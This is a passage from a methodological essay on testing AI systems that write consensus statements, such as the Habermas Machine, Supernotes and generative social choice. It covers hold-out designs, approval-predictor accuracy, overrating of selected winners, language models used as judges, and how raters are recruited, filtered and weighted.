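The 0.47 difference isolates the effect of leaving out a person's opinion. It is not the gap between contributors and the public, because the people left out had also written an opinion, waited for the result and been given every reason to think that the system had used their view. Any goodwill that comes from taking part would have raised their ratings too, so the comparison does not measure the effect of participation.

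The average also combines united groups with divided ones. In about half of the groups of five, everyone was on the same side of the question, so the other four opinions probably covered much of what the missing person would have said. The gap may be much larger when the missing person is the only dissenter. Anyone repeating the test should report results for dissenters separately, because their approval is most in doubt.

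Tessler and colleagues ran a related test on critiques. In their main experiments, participants chose the revised statement over the initial one 64% to 68% of the time. But the revised statement always came later, after participants had done more work, and people sometimes value a result more because they worked for it.

The researchers therefore recruited another 245 people in 50 groups. These participants wrote opinions and critiques as before, then rated and ranked statements from two versions of the system, one that had received the critiques and one that had not. Participants saw both kinds of statement after writing their critiques, so the extra effort could not explain a preference between them. They ranked the statements that used the critiques higher, and the difference remained after the researchers accounted for length (regression coefficient 0.34, standard error 0.12).

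This is good evidence that the system uses critiques. It is not evidence about outsiders, because all 245 people had contributed opinions to both kinds of statement. It also does not show what happens to an individual whose critique has no influence, because the researchers withheld the whole group's critiques at once. A tester could find out by silently dropping one member's critique and comparing that person's rating with the other members' ratings, as in the opinion test.

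### A trial with outside raters

In the generative social choice trial, unlike in the DeepMind experiments, people who had contributed nothing rated the statements, and the contributors never saw them.

Fish and colleagues ran the trial on 8 and 9 August 2024. They recruited 100 US residents through Prolific, an online platform for finding research participants, and matched the sample to the population by gender and 2020 presidential vote. The contributors answered four open questions about abortion, such as whether it should be legal and what their opinions were based on. They then summed up their position in three sentences and rated the five example statements mentioned earlier. The median contributor took 26 minutes, whereas participants in the 2022 study had five minutes to write an opinion.

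The system produced its slate of five statements from these answers. Three were clearly pro-choice and one was clearly pro-life. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship and making it less common through means other than legislation. For comparison, the researchers gave the 100 contributors' written answers to GPT-4o, the OpenAI language model that their system also used, and prompted it to write five statements directly.

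They then recruited a validation sample of another 100 US residents, matched in the same way. These people rated how well each of the ten statements, shown in random order, captured their view. For each slate, the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement, choosing the assignment that gave the highest average rating.

| Validation sample's rating of the assigned statement | System's slate | GPT-4o's direct slate |
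|---|---|---|
| "Exceptionally" (6) | 54 people | 50 people |
| "Excellently" (5) | 30 people | 28 people |
| Below "well" (under 3) | 1 person | 3 people |
| Average | 5.31 | 5.15 |

Of the 100 people, 84 felt that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". None of them had contributed to the slate, so the result can't be due to people recognising their own words or wanting to approve of something they had helped to make. On this point, it is stronger evidence than the contributors' ratings in the DeepMind studies.

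It is weaker evidence about the predictions, because the researchers assigned people to statements after seeing their ratings, which easily produces high figures. Suppose people rated five statements at random from 0 to 6, with each rating equally likely. About 54 in 100 would give at least one statement a 6, and about 81 would give at least one a 5 or a 6. Requiring 20 people per statement could only lower these figures. The participants were presumably not answering at random, and a person who says that a statement captures their view exceptionally well has good reason to feel represented. Still, the total of 84 is less remarkable than it first appears.

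The comparison with the direct slate is more informative, because the same people rated both and the researchers used the same matching method. The system's slate did better, but only by 84 people to 78, and by 0.16 points on average. The test covered only one pair of slates on one question, so a difference of six people is weak evidence that the system would usually do better.

For each slate, the researchers also checked whether some other statement would have served a group of 20 or more people better. They used the five statements on the rival slate as alternatives. The largest group that an alternative would have served better was five people for the system's slate and nine for GPT-4o's, but five statements are a tiny part of everything that someone could have written.

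A stricter version of the trial would test the assignments too. The new participants would describe their views, the predictor would assign each of them to a statement, and the participants would then rate the slate. Their ratings would show whether the system can predict which statement suits each person. The published trial shows only that five statements based on 100 people's opinions covered the views of another 100 people well.

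### Matching the hold-out to the claim

A tester can measure the gap in approval between contributors and outsiders by having both rate the same statement. For example, ten people might each write an opinion on a question. The tester would pick five of the opinions at random for the system to use in writing and selecting the statement, and all ten people would rate it. The predictor could forecast the other five people's ratings, as long as those forecasts didn't influence the selection. Another five people who had written nothing could also rate the statement, to show whether writing an opinion changes approval.

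A broad claim usually requires combining several hold-outs. For instance, a tester who claims that the public will approve of statements on new subjects has to hold out topics as well as people and their opinions.

| Claim | What to hold out |
|---|---|
| The predictor can forecast a known person's rating of another statement on the same question | That person's ratings of the statement, including repeats and any pairs that reveal them |
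| The system works on new questions about familiar subjects | Every opinion, statement and rating for the test questions |
| The system works on new subjects | Whole topics |
| The system will work on future posts | Everything after a cut-off date, including ratings used to calculate raters' scores |
| The predictor works for people it was not trained on | All ratings by the test participants |
| The statement reflects the particular opinions or critiques the system received | Some contributors' opinions or critiques, without telling them |
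| The people consulted approve of the statement | Their ratings, but not their opinions |
| The wider public approves of the statement | The ratings and opinions of the people who will judge it |

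## Testing the predictor before testing the statements

People may dislike a statement because the approval predictor was bad or because the candidate statements were, and testing the predictor separately shows which. Accuracy can mean correctly forecasting how one person will rate a statement, what score a group will give it, or which of several statements the group will score highest. A consensus-search system depends on the third kind of accuracy, but papers most often quote figures for the first.

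### Individual ratings

De and colleagues report an AUC of 0.85 for the Supernotes predictor, on ratings it had not trained on. AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well a predictor ranks cases. For the verdict "helpful", it is the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability of "helpful" to a rating that really was "helpful" than to one that wasn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. (There are three possible verdicts, so the published figure combines several such comparisons.)

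A predictor can have a high AUC without being able to distinguish good notes from bad ones. Suppose half of all raters call 90% of notes helpful and the other half call 10% helpful, whatever the notes contain. A predictor that used only which half a rater belonged to would have an AUC of 0.90, but it would forecast the same average rating for every note, making it useless for choosing between them. The Supernotes predictor receives a number for each rater's leniency, so some of its 0.85 AUC probably comes from differences in leniency between raters.

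Fish and colleagues checked for this problem by comparing pairs of their 500 predictions of how people would rate statements about abortion, and counting how often the higher prediction went with the higher real rating. The predictor ordered 86.7% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for a constant guess. It ordered 87.4% correctly when both ratings came from the same participant, which rules out help from differences in how generously people rate, and 83.3% when both ratings were of the same statement, which rules out help from differences in how popular statements are. The predictor was therefore using information about how particular people respond to particular statements.

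These pairs were probably easier than the choices the system has to make. Each of the five example statements took a distinct position on abortion, so it is easy to predict that someone who has written three paragraphs in favour of legal abortion will prefer a pro-choice statement to a pro-life one. Most of the predictor's mistakes were on pairs whose real ratings were only one step apart, and the ratings of two drafts written for the same cluster of people are likely to be that close.

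Bakker and colleagues compared the DeepMind predictor with six simple rules for guessing which of two statements a person would prefer. One rule always picked the longer statement. The other five picked the statement whose wording overlapped more with the person's written opinion, each using a different measure of overlap. The predictor beat all six. A second round of training data improved its accuracy by about one percentage point, but the researchers trained each version only once, so a difference that small could be due to chance.

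The comparison shows that the predictor had learned more than a preference for statements that are long or repeat the person's own words. But a predictor that ignored the person's opinion and only recognised clear, moderate and well-argued text might also beat all six rules. A tester could check for this by replacing the person's opinion with one from someone else in the group, preferably someone on the other side of the issue, and measuring how far the predictor's accuracy falls.

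The DeepMind test pairs were also easier than the real task. They came from experiments that compared the main system with weaker ones, including versions of the language model without extra training, whose statements people liked much less. A predictor can get many of those pairs right by telling a strong system from a weak one. In use, all 16 candidates come from the same system, so both statements in each test pair should too.

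Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, tried a predictor that needs no training on ratings. They gave a small language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, a person's opinion and a statement, and calculated how probable the model found the statement as a paraphrase of the opinion. The score is the average log probability of the statement's tokens (words or pieces of words):

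$$s=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\log p(a_k\mid \text{opinion},a_1,\ldots,a_{k-1})$$

where $a_1,\ldots,a_M$ are the tokens. For 42 people who had each rated five statements about abortion, they calculated the rank correlation between these scores and the person's ratings. The correlation rose as they gave the model a quarter, a half, three quarters and then all of the person's opinion, but Blair and Larson describe it as still "somewhat low" at the end.

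The rise suggests that the score reflects the person's opinion. The low final value is unsurprising, since a statement made of predictable phrases can be probable even if the person doesn't like it. The measurement is also noisy. With five statements per person, guessing would produce individual correlations with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the average over 42 people would have a standard error of about 0.08. The data came from the generative social choice project, but Blair and Larson describe 42 people and a five-point scale, whereas the trial published by Fish and colleagues had 100 people and a seven-point scale. This makes the two sets of results hard to compare directly.

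### Group scores

Individual errors can cancel out when a system averages over a group, but only if they are independent. Suppose a predictor's error for each person has a standard deviation of one rating point. If the errors are independent, the error in the mean has a standard deviation of 0.45 points for five people and 0.1 for a hundred. If half of the error variance is instead common to everyone, perhaps because the predictor overrates fluent writing, the standard deviation is 0.77 points for five people and never falls below 0.71, however large the group. A test on individual ratings could give the same accuracy in both cases.

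The lowest rating in a group is harder to predict than the mean rating. If five people would all give a statement a 5, and the predictor's errors are independent with a standard deviation of one point, the lowest of the five predictions will be about 3.8 on average. The system would report a dissatisfied member in a group where everyone is equally satisfied. It would also favor statements for which the predictor happened not to badly underestimate anyone's rating.

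The DeepMind results fit this concern, though they don't prove it. Choosing candidates by predicted minimum did not reliably raise the real minimum. In the only one of these comparisons that differed clearly from chance, candidates chosen for the highest predicted minimum had a lower real minimum than those chosen for the highest predicted mean. Bakker and colleagues suggest that the rules tend to favour similar statements, since choosing by the mean already helps the least satisfied person. Noisy predictions of the minimum could also explain the results, as could scores that aren't comparable between people.

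The way a system turns probabilities into ratings also affects the group score. Supernotes draws each simulated juror's verdict at random according to its predicted probability. If it always took the most likely verdict, a note that every juror had a 55% chance of rating "helpful" would get the same unanimous verdict as a note with a 95% chance. Both would score about 0.6 under the Community Notes formula. De and colleagues found that the random draws cut the average error in note scores from 0.16 to 0.09.

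Random draws work only if the probabilities are calibrated. For example, of all the ratings the predictor gives a 70% chance of being "helpful", about 70% should be "helpful". De and colleagues checked this for all three verdicts and found no systematic over- or underconfidence.

The draws also add noise, and each candidate gets its own random jury, so a candidate can gain from a lucky set of draws. Entering each juror's expected rating instead would avoid the noise from the draws. It would give the same score on average, because the scoring step is an ordinary least-squares fit when the jurors' positions are fixed. For example, a juror with a 60% chance of "helpful", 25% of "somewhat helpful" and 15% of "not helpful" would count as 0.725. The generative social choice predictor already works like this, returning the probability-weighted average of the possible ratings.

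For slates of statements, there is a mathematical account of how individual errors affect the group. The original guarantee, that no large enough group would all do better with some other statement, assumed perfect predictions. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, allow every prediction to be wrong by up to $\beta$ points and the generated statements to fall up to $\delta$ points short of the level requested. They prove that the guarantee then weakens by

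$$2\beta+\delta$$

points. The predictor's error counts twice because it can underrate the statement that a group would have liked and overrate the one that the group gets. On a six-point scale, errors of up to one point mean that the guarantee only rules out shortfalls of more than two points, even if the writer is perfect. And $\beta$ has to cover the worst prediction. The average error of 0.93 points in the abortion survey is no such limit, because some individual errors were presumably much larger.

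Worst cases may be rare, so Boehmer and colleagues also simulated 100 artificial populations. With no errors, their most careful algorithm never broke the original guarantee. With moderate errors in both the predictions and the writing, it broke the guarantee in 45 populations, and with larger errors, in all 100. The simulation changed several kinds of error at once, so the increase can't be attributed to the predictor alone.

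### Choosing the best candidate

De and colleagues directly tested whether a simulated jury could pick the highest-scoring note. For past posts with several proposed notes, they used the jury to predict each note's score. The note with the highest predicted score also had the highest score from real ratings 70% of the time, 1.94 times as often as with random guessing.

The predictor succeeded on 76% of posts with two notes, 73% of those with three and 49% of those with more. Guessing would succeed on 50%, 33% and at most 25% respectively, so the predictor was clearly useful in all three groups. But the system itself chooses among 100 candidates, all based on the same few notes, and those are likely to be much more alike than notes that different users wrote independently. The historical test did not measure the predictor's success rate on that task.

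A success rate also counts all mistakes equally. If the best note scores 0.41, choosing one that scores 0.40 makes little difference, but choosing one that scores 0.10 is a serious failure. A more useful measure is the average gap between the real scores of the chosen candidate and the best one available. To measure this gap, the tester has to collect real ratings of the losing candidates as well as the winner.

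Even a reasonably good predictor will usually overrate the statement it puts first. Suppose there are 16 candidates whose true average ratings vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and the predictor's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. Assume that both follow a bell curve and are independent of each other. The predicted ratings then vary more than the true ones, with a standard deviation of

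$$\sqrt{0.3^2+0.5^2}\approx0.583$$

The highest of 16 values drawn from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's predicted lead over the average candidate is

$$1.77\times0.583\approx1.03$$

Only part of that lead is real. The share of the variation in predictions that reflects true differences is

$$\frac{0.3^2}{0.3^2+0.5^2}=\frac{0.09}{0.34}\approx0.265$$

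and the winner's expected true lead is therefore

$$1.03\times0.265\approx0.27$$

The other 0.76 points are prediction error. Choosing the candidate with the highest prediction favours candidates with large upward errors, even though the errors average zero over all 16.

Selection still helps in this example. A perfect predictor would gain 0.53 points, and this one gains about half of that, which is only about a quarter of the gain it forecasts. In a test on pairs of candidates, it would order 67% of the pairs correctly, which most people would call a modest success.

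| Candidates | Typical prediction error | Winner's predicted lead | Winner's expected true lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 1.03 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 1.46 | 0.39 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

With 16 candidates, reducing the predictor's error from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the winner's true lead but lowers its predicted lead. A team that reported the winner's predicted score as its result could therefore improve that result by making its predictor worse. The result has to come from people's ratings of the winner instead.

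In principle, a tester could multiply every predicted lead by 0.265, which would make the winner's forecast right on average. A well-calibrated predictor already includes this correction. But a predictor can be calibrated across thousands of posts and still exaggerate the differences between candidates for a single post, where the true differences are much smaller. It can also be calibrated on human-written text but make different errors on text from a language model.

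The Supernotes experiment may show some of this overrating. It used only supernotes with predicted scores above 0.4, but their average score was 0.32 when recruited participants rated them, at least 0.08 below the average prediction. Some or even all of the shortfall could be because the participants were not regular Community Notes raters and each note received only about five ratings, but it is in the direction we would expect from the selection example.

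The same problem affects Fish and colleagues' comparison of generated statements with participants' own, which they scored with their predictor. They took 1,000 random groups of four participants and judged each statement by the lowest predicted rating in the group. A randomly chosen generated statement beat all four participants' statements 61.1% of the time, and the best of four generated statements did so 79.0% of the time. But the same predictor both chose the best statement and judged it, so the increase of 18 percentage points is partly real improvement and partly the predictor's overestimates.

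### Errors that differ between groups

The published accuracy figures above pool all raters, so they can hide poor predictions for a minority. Suppose that 70% of raters belong to one party and 30% to another, and that a predictor orders 89% of pairs correctly for the larger party but only 59% for the smaller. Its overall accuracy is a respectable-looking 80%, even though it does little better than chance for the smaller party.

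Errors in a consistent direction are worse, because they can change which statement wins. In the earlier two-party example, 90% of the larger party and 40% of the smaller approved of statement A, while 70% and 67% approved of statement B. If a predictor gets everything right except A's approval in the smaller party, which it forecasts at 70%, its forecast of A's total approval is too high by only nine people in 100. But A now appears to beat B, by 70% to 67%, on approval in whichever party likes the statement less. The system would put forward a statement that most of the smaller party rejects, and it would look like common ground in the predicted scores.

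The developers of these systems recognise the risk. Fish and colleagues write that researchers must study and counteract language models' biases against groups of people and viewpoints before anyone uses their process for high-stakes decisions. Boehmer and colleagues warn that wrong predictions of people's ratings could distort which views appear on a slate.

A tester should therefore report accuracy separately for each side of the chosen divide, along with the average signed error, which shows whether the predictor overstates or understates that side's approval. The tester should also report these figures separately for the selected statements, since a predictor might be fair on ordinary candidates but still overstate one side's approval of the winners. Fish and colleagues have published their participants' full responses, so another team could start by splitting the 500 predictions by whether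 participants thought abortion should be legal.

Language models can also share a bias that affects everyone. Boehmer and colleagues noticed that the models they used tended to rate short, generic statements too favourably. Left alone, that bias would push a system towards vague text. They dealt with it by having the model give two scores from 1 to 6, one for how far the person would agree with the statement and one for how much of the detail in the person's own text appears in it. In their experiments, the final score was

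$$\text{agreement}-\frac{6-\text{specificity}}{5}$$

A statement with perfect agreement and no detail scores 5, the same as one with full detail and an agreement score of 5. This correction is sensible, but the resulting score no longer predicts a person's answer to any single question. To check it, a tester would have to ask people about agreement and detail separately.

### Language models as judges

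Fish and colleagues did eventually show their final slate to people. The two 2025 papers had only language models judge their final statements.

Boehmer and colleagues tested their system, PROSE, on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on suggestions from 41 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky. They write that asking users to rate the slates would have been ideal but was infeasible for these datasets. Because scoring the slates with PROSE's own predictor would favour PROSE, they used a separate judge. It ran on the same model as the predictor, GPT-4o, but with different instructions, which told it to reason step by step before giving a score from 1 to 6.

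PROSE had the highest average score on all four datasets. On the Bowling Green suggestions, it scored 3.54, against 3.06 for a slate that GPT-4o wrote directly from the same material. The matching of people to statements favored the direct slate, because the researchers used the judge's scores to match people to its statements but kept PROSE's own matching for PROSE. They estimate that PROSE would have scored about 15% higher with the same advantage.

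The judge's scores had a relatively low correlation with those of PROSE's predictor. Boehmer and colleagues present this as a sign of independence, and it does make it less likely that the judge repeats the predictor's mistakes. But both are supposed to measure the same preferences. If their errors are independent, the correlation between them is the product of their correlations with people's real ratings. For example, if the correlation between them were 0.4 and the judge's correlation with real ratings were 0.9, the predictor's would be only 0.44. If they share some errors, as two versions of one model may well do, their real accuracy is lower still.

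The significance tests don't solve this problem. They treat each simulated rating as data about a person, so they show that PROSE's higher ratings from the judge are unlikely to be due to which people were sampled. If GPT-4o gives higher ratings to PROSE's style of writing and people don't, a larger sample would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

Blair and Larson used a judge that was much closer to the system it was judging. Their method builds a statement token by token, looking for the text that the least satisfied person's simulated model finds most probable. They then measured the results by perplexity, which is

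$$\exp(-s)$$

with $s$ the average log probability defined earlier. Lower values mean that the model finds the text more predictable. For each statement, they took the highest perplexity among the models that stood in for the group's members. Their best search method averaged 2.87 over three questions, the best of four ordinary samples averaged 6.35, and the original Habermas Machine statements averaged 15.69.

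The same Llama model wrote the new statements, guided the search and calculated the final scores. The search selected for low perplexity, so the result mainly shows that the search worked. The Habermas Machine was at a particular disadvantage because a different language model had written its statements, which Blair and Larson suggest as a possible reason for its high perplexity. They also ran experiments with another model and with a language model as judge, but neither replaces people's ratings. In their own correlation test, this kind of score was only weakly correlated with people's ratings.

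These results are still useful for development. A team can use a simulated judge to compare hundreds of designs in an afternoon and discard the ones that do badly, as long as it does not present the judge's verdict as people's approval. To claim approval, the team would need people to write opinions and then rate both the new statements and the ones they are supposed to beat. Even a modest sample would show whether people's preferences match the judge's, and the team could then estimate how much of the lead the judge gave the new statements to believe.

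## Recruiting raters who represent the people concerned

Real ratings show how the raters feel about a statement, but they may not show how a town or a country would feel. That depends on how the tester recruited the raters, and recruiting more people in the same way doesn't fix a bad method. For example, a survey of ten thousand motoring club members would give a very precise estimate of what members think about lower speed limits, but the general public could think something quite different.

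### Crowds, quotas, lotteries and volunteers

Most published tests of consensus-search systems used crowdsourcing platforms, which are websites where people sign up to do short paid tasks. Bakker and colleagues recruited UK residents this way and paid them about £15 an hour on average. The study cost about £46,000, or roughly £14 per participant.

This is a convenience sample of people who had registered on the platform, saw the task and wanted to do it. The format narrowed the sample further, because participants had to wait in an online lobby until enough people had joined to form a group, then work together for 45 minutes to an hour. The researchers removed anyone who ran out of time more than once. The results therefore apply most directly to platform users who have a free hour and can read and type fairly quickly. Applying them to the British public requires assuming that other people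 would have reacted in much the same way.

Researchers usually draw a quota sample from the same kind of platform, but they set targets for its makeup. Fish and colleagues matched their sample to the population by gender and past vote. De and colleagues recruited equal numbers from the left and the right, both for their main experiment and for a 20-person follow-up. They used the CloudResearch Connect panel and admitted only English-speaking adults living in the United States.

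A quota that matches the population's proportions helps to estimate what share of the public would approve. A quota of equal numbers from each side keeps one side from dominating the average and makes the estimates for both sides equally precise. In these experiments, though, neither side's estimate could be very precise. If 70% of the 21 people on one side approved, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points either way. With ten people on a side, it would be about 28.

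Choosing raters by lottery avoids depending on who happens to have joined a panel. Spada and Peixoto trace the idea of an assembly that could represent the views of all citizens to the political scientist Robert Dahl in 1970. The simplest lottery would give everyone the same chance of selection, but Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues point out in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* that this is impossible in practice, because only a fraction of the people invited are willing to serve.

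Organisers can respond by holding a second lottery among those who accept, with a set number of places for each age band, region and so on (stratification). According to the University of Zurich's *Composition*, a page about the Swiss Citizens' Assembly 2025, 2,004 people registered to take part, most of them men, and the second lottery corrected the imbalance.

Finally, some tests rely on volunteers from an existing community, such as the Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders or the people who rate notes on X. They are the right raters for claims about that community, but they may be very unlike everyone else.

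| Method | Population it supports a claim about | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdsourcing platform | People who do paid online tasks | Nobody controls who takes part |
| Quota sample from a panel | Panel members, in the proportions set by the quotas | People within each quota may be unusual |
| Lottery with stratification | The public, as far as willing people resemble unwilling ones | Many people decline |
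| Volunteers on a platform | Active members of that platform | They chose the activity because it interests them |

### Why matching demographics may not match opinions

Suppose half of the people in every age group support a new tax, but among members of an online panel, 65% of every age group support it. A tester who recruits from the panel and matches the public's age distribution will still find 65% support, because age doesn't explain the difference between the panel and the public.

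The same problem can affect a lottery. Suppose half of the public likes looking for a compromise and half finds it pointless. If 4% of the first half accept an invitation and 2% of the second half do, two-thirds of the people who accept will like compromise. The second lottery can use official statistics to balance age, gender and region, but it can't balance attitudes to compromise, which no census records. These volunteers would probably rate a compromise statement more favorably than the public would. People who distrust AI may also be more likely to decline if the invitation mentions it.

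Matching raters to the public by their position on the issue is better, but the two groups can still differ in how strongly they feel. Suppose 30% of both the public and the sample oppose a housing development. Half of the opponents in the public feel strongly about it, but only a fifth of those in the sample do. A compromise statement wins approval from 70% of the mild opponents and 10% of the strong ones. Its approval among opponents would then be 58% in the sample but only 40% in the public. The statement would look like common ground even though most opponents in the public reject it.

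A tester can check for both problems by asking raters a few questions from a high-quality national survey and comparing the full range of their answers with the survey's. The seven-point position ratings that Bakker and colleagues collected before each discussion would suit this comparison because they record how strongly people agree or disagree. Similar results on several related questions would be reassuring, but the raters could still differ from the population on the question being tested.

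Bakker and colleagues acknowledge that recruiting only UK participants from a crowdsourcing platform made their sample less diverse. Their system's advantage over weaker ones was clearest at the top of the rating scale, and they suggest that a homogeneous sample may have inflated agreement with all the statements. If most participants already "agree" with an ordinary statement, a better one can do little more than move them to "strongly agree".

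Even a moderate difference in opinion between a platform's members and the public would have a large effect on small groups. If the public splits 60 to 40 on a question, about 9% of randomly formed groups of five will all be on the same side. If the platform's members split 80 to 20, about 33% will. It is much easier to write a statement that everyone accepts when the group is all on one side, so the system's approval would be higher on the platform than among the public. The effect on its lead over another system is less clear, because easier groups help that system too.

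The researchers are also concerned that the statements may reflect the views or biases of the people they sampled. The same kind of crowd supplied both the training and test ratings. A predictor that had learned the tastes of platform users would therefore do well in the test, even if it did badly with other people.

### Dropping inconsistent raters

Paid participants sometimes click through a task without reading it. To find them, Bakker and colleagues showed every candidate statement twice, in a new random order the second time, and measured how consistently each person rated it. They used linearly weighted Cohen's kappa, which can be written as

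$$\kappa=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the average gap between a person's first and second ratings of the same statement. $D_e$ is the average gap that would arise by chance if the person gave the same ratings but the second set had no connection to the first. A person who repeats every rating exactly scores 1, and someone who answers at random scores about 0.

In early batches of training data, the scores formed two clusters, separated at around 0.6, which psychologists also often treat as the border between moderate and substantial agreement. The researchers therefore dropped everyone who scored below 0.6, keeping 1,028 of the 1,524 people who took part in training (67%) and 1,164 of the 1,687 in evaluation (69%).

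Removing random answers would give a better estimate of what people think when they pay attention, because random answers pull every comparison towards a tie. If attentive people prefer one system's statements 75% of the time and a fifth of the sample chooses at random, the measured preference will be only 70%.

But kappa depends on how much of the scale a person uses, as well as on their attention. Suppose two people's first and second ratings differ by half a point on average. One person uses most of the scale, so chance would produce an average gap of 1.5 points, and their kappa is 0.67. The other gives only 5s and 6s, in equal numbers, so chance would produce an average gap of half a point, and their kappa is 0. The filter keeps the first person and drops the second, although their ratings changed by the same amount on average.

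In an even more extreme case, someone who gives every statement a 5 on both occasions, apart from a single 6 the second time, also scores 0. They might not have been reading, or they might have mildly agreed with a set of very similar statements. A consensus-search system produces such statements, so the filter may remove some of the people who find them all acceptable, as well as people who are unsure what they think.

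In total, the evaluation lost 523 people, or 31%. Losing them can make even a perfectly representative sample unrepresentative if slow readers or people with weak opinions are more likely to be filtered out. If 70% of the remaining people approve of a statement but only 40% of the dropped people do, the true figure for the full sample is 61%. If nothing is known about the dropped people's views, the true figure could be anywhere from 48% to 79%. The filter could also lower measured approval, if the dropped people are more favourable than the rest.

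The filter matters more for results about whole groups. If each person independently has a 69% chance of passing, only about 16% of groups of five will keep all their members. When a group has a single dissenter, the filter has a 31% chance of removing that person's ratings. The lowest remaining rating could then come from someone in the majority, and everyone in the group would appear to accept the wording.

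With little extra work, testers can limit the damage from dropping raters. They should set the threshold for dropping people before they see the evaluation ratings, report the main results with and without the dropped raters, and compare those raters with the rest by demographics and initial stance. They could also detect inattention with questions unrelated to the issue, such as an instruction to select a particular answer. If a rater's two ratings differ only slightly, averaging them reduces the noise and keeps the rater in the sample.

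### The virtual citizens' assembly

The best check on the DeepMind crowd samples is the virtual citizens' assembly that Tessler and colleagues ran with the Habermas Machine in April and May 2023. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit experienced in running citizens' assemblies, recruited 200 people for it by stratified random selection. The sample matched the UK population on age, gender identity, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region.

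The participants met online for one hour a week for three weeks. In each session, they discussed three questions in small groups, using the same procedure as the crowd participants. The sessions had no expert testimony or fact-finding, which a full citizens' assembly would normally include.

The nine questions covered immigration, the retirement age, the prison population, Brexit, climate change, universal childcare, the minimum wage, national pride and the value of the internet. The researchers chose them because people in the training data had rated these topics as highly important. This makes the assembly a harder test than one on policies that few people care about. Support also varied before the discussions, with 77% of participants in favour of raising the minimum wage and 75% in favour of reaching net zero emissions, but only 42% in favour of encouraging national pride.

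Tessler and colleagues report that the assembly endorsed the group statements at high levels, similar to those in the crowd samples. This is good evidence that the earlier approval did not depend on the age, class or regional mix of a crowdsourcing platform. It also addresses the worry about training and testing on the same kind of people, because the system was trained on a crowd and then worked for people recruited differently.

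However, none of the five dimensions was political, so the assembly could have matched the population on all of them and still contained too many people from one party or too few with strong views. The organisers could have added a sixth, such as how people voted in the 2016 Brexit referendum. The assembly also included only people who had agreed to spend an hour a week discussing politics, which many people wouldn't do.

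With 200 people, the margin of error for a single percentage is at least 7 points, and probably more, because members of a group rate the same statements and influence each other's results. A minority that makes up a tenth of the population would have about 20 members in the assembly, so the margin for that minority would be around 22 points. The assembly's results are therefore much better evidence about the public overall than about any small part of it.

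The assembly also did not include the contest with human mediators, which Tessler and colleagues ran as a separate experiment with crowd participants. The assembly's results therefore support the claim that a demographically representative group approves of the AI-written statements, but not that such a group prefers them to statements written by human mediators.

### Weighting a crowd sample

Researchers who can't recruit a representative sample can adjust the one they have. Tessler and colleagues did this with propensity weighting, which gives more weight to the kinds of people who are too rare in the sample.

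In a common version of the method, the researcher combines the crowd sample with a reference sample that represents the population. A statistical model then estimates $p(x)$, the probability that a person in the combined data with characteristics $x$ came from the crowd. Each crowd participant receives the weight

$$w(x)=\frac{1-p(x)}{p(x)}$$

Suppose the crowd and the reference sample each have 1,000 people, with 80 people over 65 in the crowd and 240 in the reference sample. An older person in the combined data therefore has a 25% chance of having come from the crowd, and each older crowd participant gets a weight of 3. The same calculation gives everyone else in the crowd a weight of about 0.83. If 50% of the older participants and 70% of the others approve of a statement, weighting lowers its overall approval from 68% to 65%.

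The weighting makes the result less precise, because the result now depends heavily on 80 people. The weighted sample of 1,000 is only about as precise as an unweighted sample of 740. Weighting on several characteristics can make some weights very large, and a few unusual people can then move the result.

Tessler and colleagues found similar results after weighting their crowd samples for demographic imbalance. They report this in their supplement's section on the contest with human mediators, so the check probably applies to that comparison, which the assembly did not repeat. The check makes it less likely that a shortage of older participants, for example, explains the contest's outcome.

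But weighting can only correct for characteristics that the researchers measured. If the 80 older people on the platform are unusually comfortable with technology, giving each of them a weight of 3 triples the influence of people who are unlike most others their age. Weighting also can't change the statements, which the system wrote for groups with few older members. Recruiting more older people would have changed the opinions the system worked from, and therefore the statements as well as the ratings.

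### Answers written by AI

Participants may also ask a chatbot to write their opinion before rating the statements themselves, or let an automated agent complete the whole survey. Bakker and colleagues collected their data before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so they had less reason to worry about this than researchers who recruit online today.

Opinions written by a chatbot are likely to be more moderate and more alike than opinions written by people, which would make agreement easier to find. Automated ratings are worse, because they replace the human approval that the test is supposed to measure. They may also favour AI-written text. If people have no preference between two kinds of statement, but 10% of the sample consists of automated raters that always choose the AI-written one, the AI-written statements will win 55% of comparisons.

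A consistency filter could increase the share of automated raters in a sample, because an automated rater can easily give the same answer twice. Suppose a sample of 100 contains 10 automated raters, all of which pass the filter, and 69% of the 90 real people pass. The automated share then rises from 10% to about 14%.

Some studies took modest precautions. Bakker and colleagues disabled pasting in the box where participants wrote their opinions and told them not to consult outside sources. De and colleagues showed posts as screenshots to discourage participants from copying the text into AI tools, but the notes appeared as plain text. These measures make cheating less convenient, but a participant can retype a chatbot's answer, and many current AI systems can read images and type into a web page.

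Timed group sessions help a little, since everyone has to respond at the same pace. Researchers can also record how participants enter text, because a person composing an opinion usually pauses and makes corrections. Neither method reliably stops someone who is trying to get past it, and strict rules may exclude honest people who use dictation or translation software.

A better safeguard is for the researchers to confirm some raters' identities and then supervise them, in person or on a video call, as they rate the same statements. If supervised and online participants give similar ratings, contamination is unlikely to explain the result. The comparison needs a fair number of people. With 100 supervised raters and 1,000 online ones, it could reliably detect only differences of more than about 10 percentage points. Supervision may also change how people answer, so the supervisor should not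 be able to see their ratings.

### Other countries

The main tests with recruited raters all took place in the UK or the United States. The dialogues between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders took place elsewhere and reached high agreement, but they did not test choosing among AI-written candidate statements by predicted approval.

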